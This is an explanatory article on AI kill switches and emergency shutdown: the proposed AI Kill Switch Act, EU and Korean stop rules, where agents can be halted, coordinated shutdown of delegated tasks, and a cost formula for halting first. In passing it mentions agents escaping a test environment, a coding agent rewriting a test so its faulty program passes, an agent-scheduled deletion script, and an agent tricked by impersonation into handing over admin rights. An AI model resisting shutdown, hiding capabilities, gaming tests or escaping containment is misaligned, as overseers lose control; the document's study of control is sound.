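European rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, require a manual version as well. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The firm can therefore cancel everything at once, then use its records to decide which orders to send again.

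Neither rule reverses a completed trade. When Knight stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of unintended shares in 80 companies and had bet about $3.15 billion against 74 others, according to Courthouse News. A broker's orders also leave through a few connections that the broker controls, whereas an AI agent with internet access may have thousands of ways to act.

### An order first, objections later

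Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The bill is not law. On 26 November it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

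Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after finding that a *covered incident* had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
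- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category is very broad. A coding agent that rewrites a test so its own faulty program passes is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. But the order must be proportionate to the incident, so a secretary who shut down a popular model over one rewritten test would probably lose in court.

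The company would have to comply long before a court heard the case.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At the start | The secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then gives the order |
| As soon as practicable | The company saves the model and its records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has complied |
| Up to 48 hours after the order | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
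| Up to five days after that request | The secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal |
| Up to 60 days after the order | The company may ask a federal appeal court to review it |

The 60-day limit applies to filing the case, and the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous technology, Perez (2026) criticises the bill for reacting to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. The criticism is only partly fair, because a system could hide a capability or resist shutdown before it hurt anyone. A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers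 pushing?* (2026). Acting earlier could prevent more harm, but officials would have to rely on a forecast.

### Which company, and which machine?

The Kill Switch Act does use company law to decide which companies it covers. A company is covered if it operates the technology, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the company, is controlled by it or shares its controller. A developer therefore could not escape coverage by dividing its sales among ten subsidiaries that earned $60 million each. Officials can work out these relationships months before an emergency, when the slowness of company law hardly matters.

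The bill defines what to stop as an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. Officials don't have to find out which agents were cooperating or what their goals were. The Homeland Security Secretary would revise both definitions every year.

For the analyst, this means stopping every copy of her main model, which would also cut off its other customers and miss the checker and the deletion script. The bill might not cover either of those separately. The checker's cheaper model may have cost less than $100 million to develop, and although the definition includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously, the script uses no AI. The power to suspend a pattern of use seems more promising, because a provider could act against all the accounts behaving in a certain way without disconnecting anyone else.

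In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill's sponsors present it as a response to the Hugging Face incident, among others. The bill might not have applied to that incident, because it covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

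The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. The unreleased model would be a harder problem, because the bill covers companies only for technology they offer to others. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, powered only about 5% of the attacking agents, so an order that reached those alone would have left the rest running.

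Even that depends on how a court reads the revenue test. If the $500 million has to come from a single model, the bill would cover no model in the year of its release, since the model would have earned nothing the year before. Counting the combined revenue from all of a company's expensive models makes more sense, but the drafters should probably have made this clear.

### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to rest in a safe state.

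The Act's original timetable applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Perez objects that the Act requires somebody to build the button but does not specify who may order its use, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. If the organisation using the system has reason to think it presents a risk, the organisation has to suspend it. Public authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market, but the Act gives them no power over the button.

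The duty to provide a stop can also move to a company that can't stop the system. A firm that puts its own name on another developer's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, normally takes over the developer's duties for that system. The original developer may still run the model and be the only one able to shut it off, but it now owes the new provider only information and reasonable technical help with meeting the Act's requirements. Courts that look past the legal separation between companies do so to avoid results like this.

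Korea comes closer to halting first. The head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no single agency is responsible for preparing the shutdown.

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something. Just three of those, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running.

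### Six places to intervene

Courts can order people to stop, but Perez considers injunctions too slow for most AI emergencies. Somebody also has to notice the harm and pay for a lawsuit before a judge can act. An English court once restrained unidentified people from distributing a woman's intimate photographs after her phone went missing. A judge can therefore give an order before anyone knows whom it binds, but the photographs may spread before the people sharing them learn of it.

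An injunction can also fail because its wording is too narrow. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge issued an injunction against the ban, and the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeal court held that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the ban it named. A shutdown order that named a single AI agent could fail in the same way if the operator started an identical agent.

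Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. Of the other 241, courts stopped the system in only 41, government agencies in 58, and private organisations, usually the company responsible, in 76. Automatic cut-offs built into the system stopped it in 32.

These figures are rough. Two language models did most of the coding, and they agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases. Incidents that somebody stopped early are also less likely to be reported. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that acted with much autonomy, and many of those were vehicles or robots.

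An operator can intervene in at least six places to stop an AI agent, and these often belong to different firms. Perez distinguishes the model from the ordinary software, here called the agent program, that carries out the model's instructions.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can survive a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already given |
| Connections to tools and services | The firm using the agent | The agent program, which may try another tool |
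| The agent program's server | That firm or a cloud company | The model; a copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The agent program and requests it has already sent |
| The computer chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only purchases |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Anything running elsewhere |

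Perez correctly concludes that no halt at a single place stops the whole system, but the analyst doesn't need to do that by two in the morning. Making the old database read-only, as suggested earlier, is a halt at the second place in the table and would be enough to protect the records.

Halting an AI system at several places requires several firms to cooperate, and they may have no duty to do so. When the Conficker worm began infecting computers in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would let a public agency give emergency orders to the companies that supply computing power, host models or connect agents to their tools. Orders under the Kill Switch Act would go only to the company that operates the AI system.

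Chips could also stop by default. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Like the expiring credentials described earlier, a lapsed licence would stop agents that nobody had listed, but it would also stop everyone else using the same chips. Whoever renewed the licences would have enormous power.

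### Work that outlives the agent

Standards for AI agents often treat shutdown as a single event. The risk-management standards for agents from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommend automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that this treats an agent as one entity, although it may already have passed tasks and access keys to others, which shutting down the original agent does not stop.

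The analyst has the same difficulty with her archivist. The critique recommends blocking unapproved actions before they happen, limiting how fast agents can act and spend, and isolating them after a halt. These controls are sensible, but they come from the critic's own catalogue of 48, and the short article gives no evidence of how well they work. Isolating the sub-agents also requires knowing which they are.

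Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes how an operator could find them. The method, called *coordinated shutdown*, is intended for tests of AI agents:

1. While the agents work, the test system records every task they start, delegate or schedule, and the permissions they use. The agents cannot change these records.
2. When something goes wrong, a shutdown program uses the records to cancel running and waiting tasks, turn off schedules and withdraw access.
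3. A separate program checks whether anything is still running or could start again.
4. People decide whether to resume, after checking any saved instructions that the agents might use again.

The deletion script would appear in the records as a scheduled task, so this method would have caught it. Lu also considers a program that starts a task when it stops receiving signals from its agent. The shutdown program has to disable that task before it stops the agent, or the halt will trigger it.

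When the danger is urgent, the check comes after the halt so as not to delay it. Lu accepts that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. That is acceptable in a test, where customers are not waiting for the results, but it would be much more harmful in a hospital. Lu's article describes a design and reports no trials of it.

### When is a doubtful halt worth it?

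Suppose an operator has stopped the agents that clearly belong to a harmful system but is unsure whether one more does. Let *p* be the chance that this agent belongs, *h* the harm it does each hour if it does belong, *T* the hours needed to find out, and *c* the harm caused by halting it wrongly.

If the operator leaves it running, the expected harm is *p·h·T*. If the operator halts it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)·*c*, because the halt is a mistake only when the agent doesn't belong. Halting is worthwhile when:

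*p·h·T* > (1 − *p*)·*c*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent belongs, and that it would do $50,000 of harm an hour if it does. If checking takes ten hours, the expected harm from waiting is 0.1 × $50,000 × 10, or $50,000. Dividing by 0.9, the chance that the agent does not belong, gives a break-even cost of about $55,600. The operator should halt the agent first if halting it wrongly would cost less than that. If checking takes half an hour, the break-even cost falls to about $2,800.

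The table gives the break-even cost for other cases at the same hourly harm. Seven days is the longest the Homeland Security Secretary could take to reconsider an order under the Kill Switch Act, including the 48 hours the company has to object.

| Chance that it belongs | Half an hour | Ten hours | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $250 | $5,100 | $85,000 |
| 10% | $2,800 | $55,600 | $933,000 |
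| 50% | $25,000 | $500,000 | $8.4 million |

Slow procedures are therefore a reason to halt first. If officials had to finish a seven-day dispute before acting, even a 1% suspicion could justify stopping an agent first, though a wrongful halt would cost $80,000. Halting that agent first would be a mistake even at 50% suspicion if good records could settle the question in half an hour.

In many cases, an operator who expects an answer soon should let the agent run, then halt it if the investigation takes too long. If a wrongful halt would cost $20,000, halting the agent is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 3.6 hours away. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm works similarly.

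The formula treats the cost of a mistaken halt as a fixed sum, which suits a ruined job that has to be restarted. Often, though, the cost grows with every hour the agent stays halted. If the cost is entirely hourly, *T* appears on both sides and cancels out. With a 10% chance of $50,000 in hourly harm, halting is then worthwhile only if the interruption costs less than about $5,600 an hour, however long the investigation takes. A slow investigation strengthens the case for halting first only to the extent that some of the cost is fixed.

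Harm doesn't always build up steadily either. The deletion script does nothing for eight hours and then destroys everything within seconds. If the records are worth $2 million and the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a doubtful process will delete them, she should accept a cost of up to about $222,000 to halt it. She doesn't know about the deadline, so she can't plan to investigate for most of the evening and halt the process just before two.

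Operators usually have to guess how likely it is that an agent belongs to the group being shut down, and an operator who wants to keep an agent running can always guess low. A firm could reduce that temptation by agreeing on rough probabilities before an emergency.

### Making mistakes cheaper

The operator can also reduce the harm from a wrongful halt. Pausing an agent with its memory and unfinished work preserved does much less harm than ending its process, provided that the work can wait. Narrowing the halt also helps. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios.

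Perez suggests another approach, a compulsory delay before certain actions become irreversible. For example, deleted files would stay recoverable for a time, and bank transfers would be held before going through. If the analyst's database kept deleted records for a week, she could let the doubtful agents run while she investigated. Such delays would be a nuisance in ordinary work, so Perez would require them only where the possible harm is serious, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

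For some services, neither a pause nor a delay is safe. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. They shut off the engine intentionally and, following railway instructions, left it off, but nobody made sure the train would stay in place without it. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the hand brakes were not strong enough to hold the train alone. The train rolled about seven miles downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the explosions killed 47 people.

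An AI system that controls a hospital's medicine supply or a water plant could be similar. Lu proposes that a trusted replacement take over an essential service before the agent stops. This is good advice when a replacement exists and the agent isn't doing serious harm in the meantime. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. With this backup, the operator could halt the agent at once, and a mistake would do less harm.

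The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider switching to a backup system and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. Its clause on emergency orders requires only that the response be proportionate.

Aviation has a better procedure. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, America's aviation regulator drew a crude boundary in March 2019 by grounding every aircraft of that type before investigators had established the cause. To let planes stop safely, it allowed those already in the air to fly on to their next planned landing. The regulator lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft needed specified repairs before flying again. The Kill Switch Act sets no equivalent conditions for restarting, and its orders have no expiry date.

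### Who pays for a wrongful halt?

A power to stop things quickly attracts misuse. One British railway company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay. AI agents can be tricked more easily than train drivers. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges. Operators should therefore verify who is giving an order, using software that the agent doesn't control.

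Governments can also misuse the power or use it carelessly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials pointed to a known way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method.

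The export order was a very large-scale case of halting first. The government chose a boundary that Anthropic could not apply using its records, so American customers lost the models too. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The Kill Switch Act would provide more of a process than the export order did. Even so, the secretary would only have to consult two other officials before deciding that an incident had occurred, and a request to reconsider would not suspend an order made under the Act. Perez would add written reasons, prompt review, and automatic expiry unless officials showed a fresh need.

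None of this would compensate the customers who lost nearly three weeks of service. Someone who obtains a freezing order in England has to promise compensation if the order turns out to be wrong, but the Kill Switch Act has no equivalent requirement. Perez criticises existing rules for not settling who is liable for wrongful stops, but doesn't propose who should pay.

The omission affects the decision as well as the victims. In the formula above, one person weighs both kinds of loss. In practice, the public may blame an official who fails to prevent a disaster, while the company and its customers bear the losses from an unnecessary halt, so the official has reason to order too many halts. Knight's managers had the opposite incentive, since any halt would have lost their own firm business, while much of the danger fell on the rest of the market.

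If the government had to pay for every mistake, officials might hesitate during the critical half-hour. Paying only bystanders might be a workable compromise. A public fund or a levy on AI companies would compensate customers who had nothing to do with the incident, and the company that built the system would bear its own losses as a cost of selling something that may need an emergency stop.
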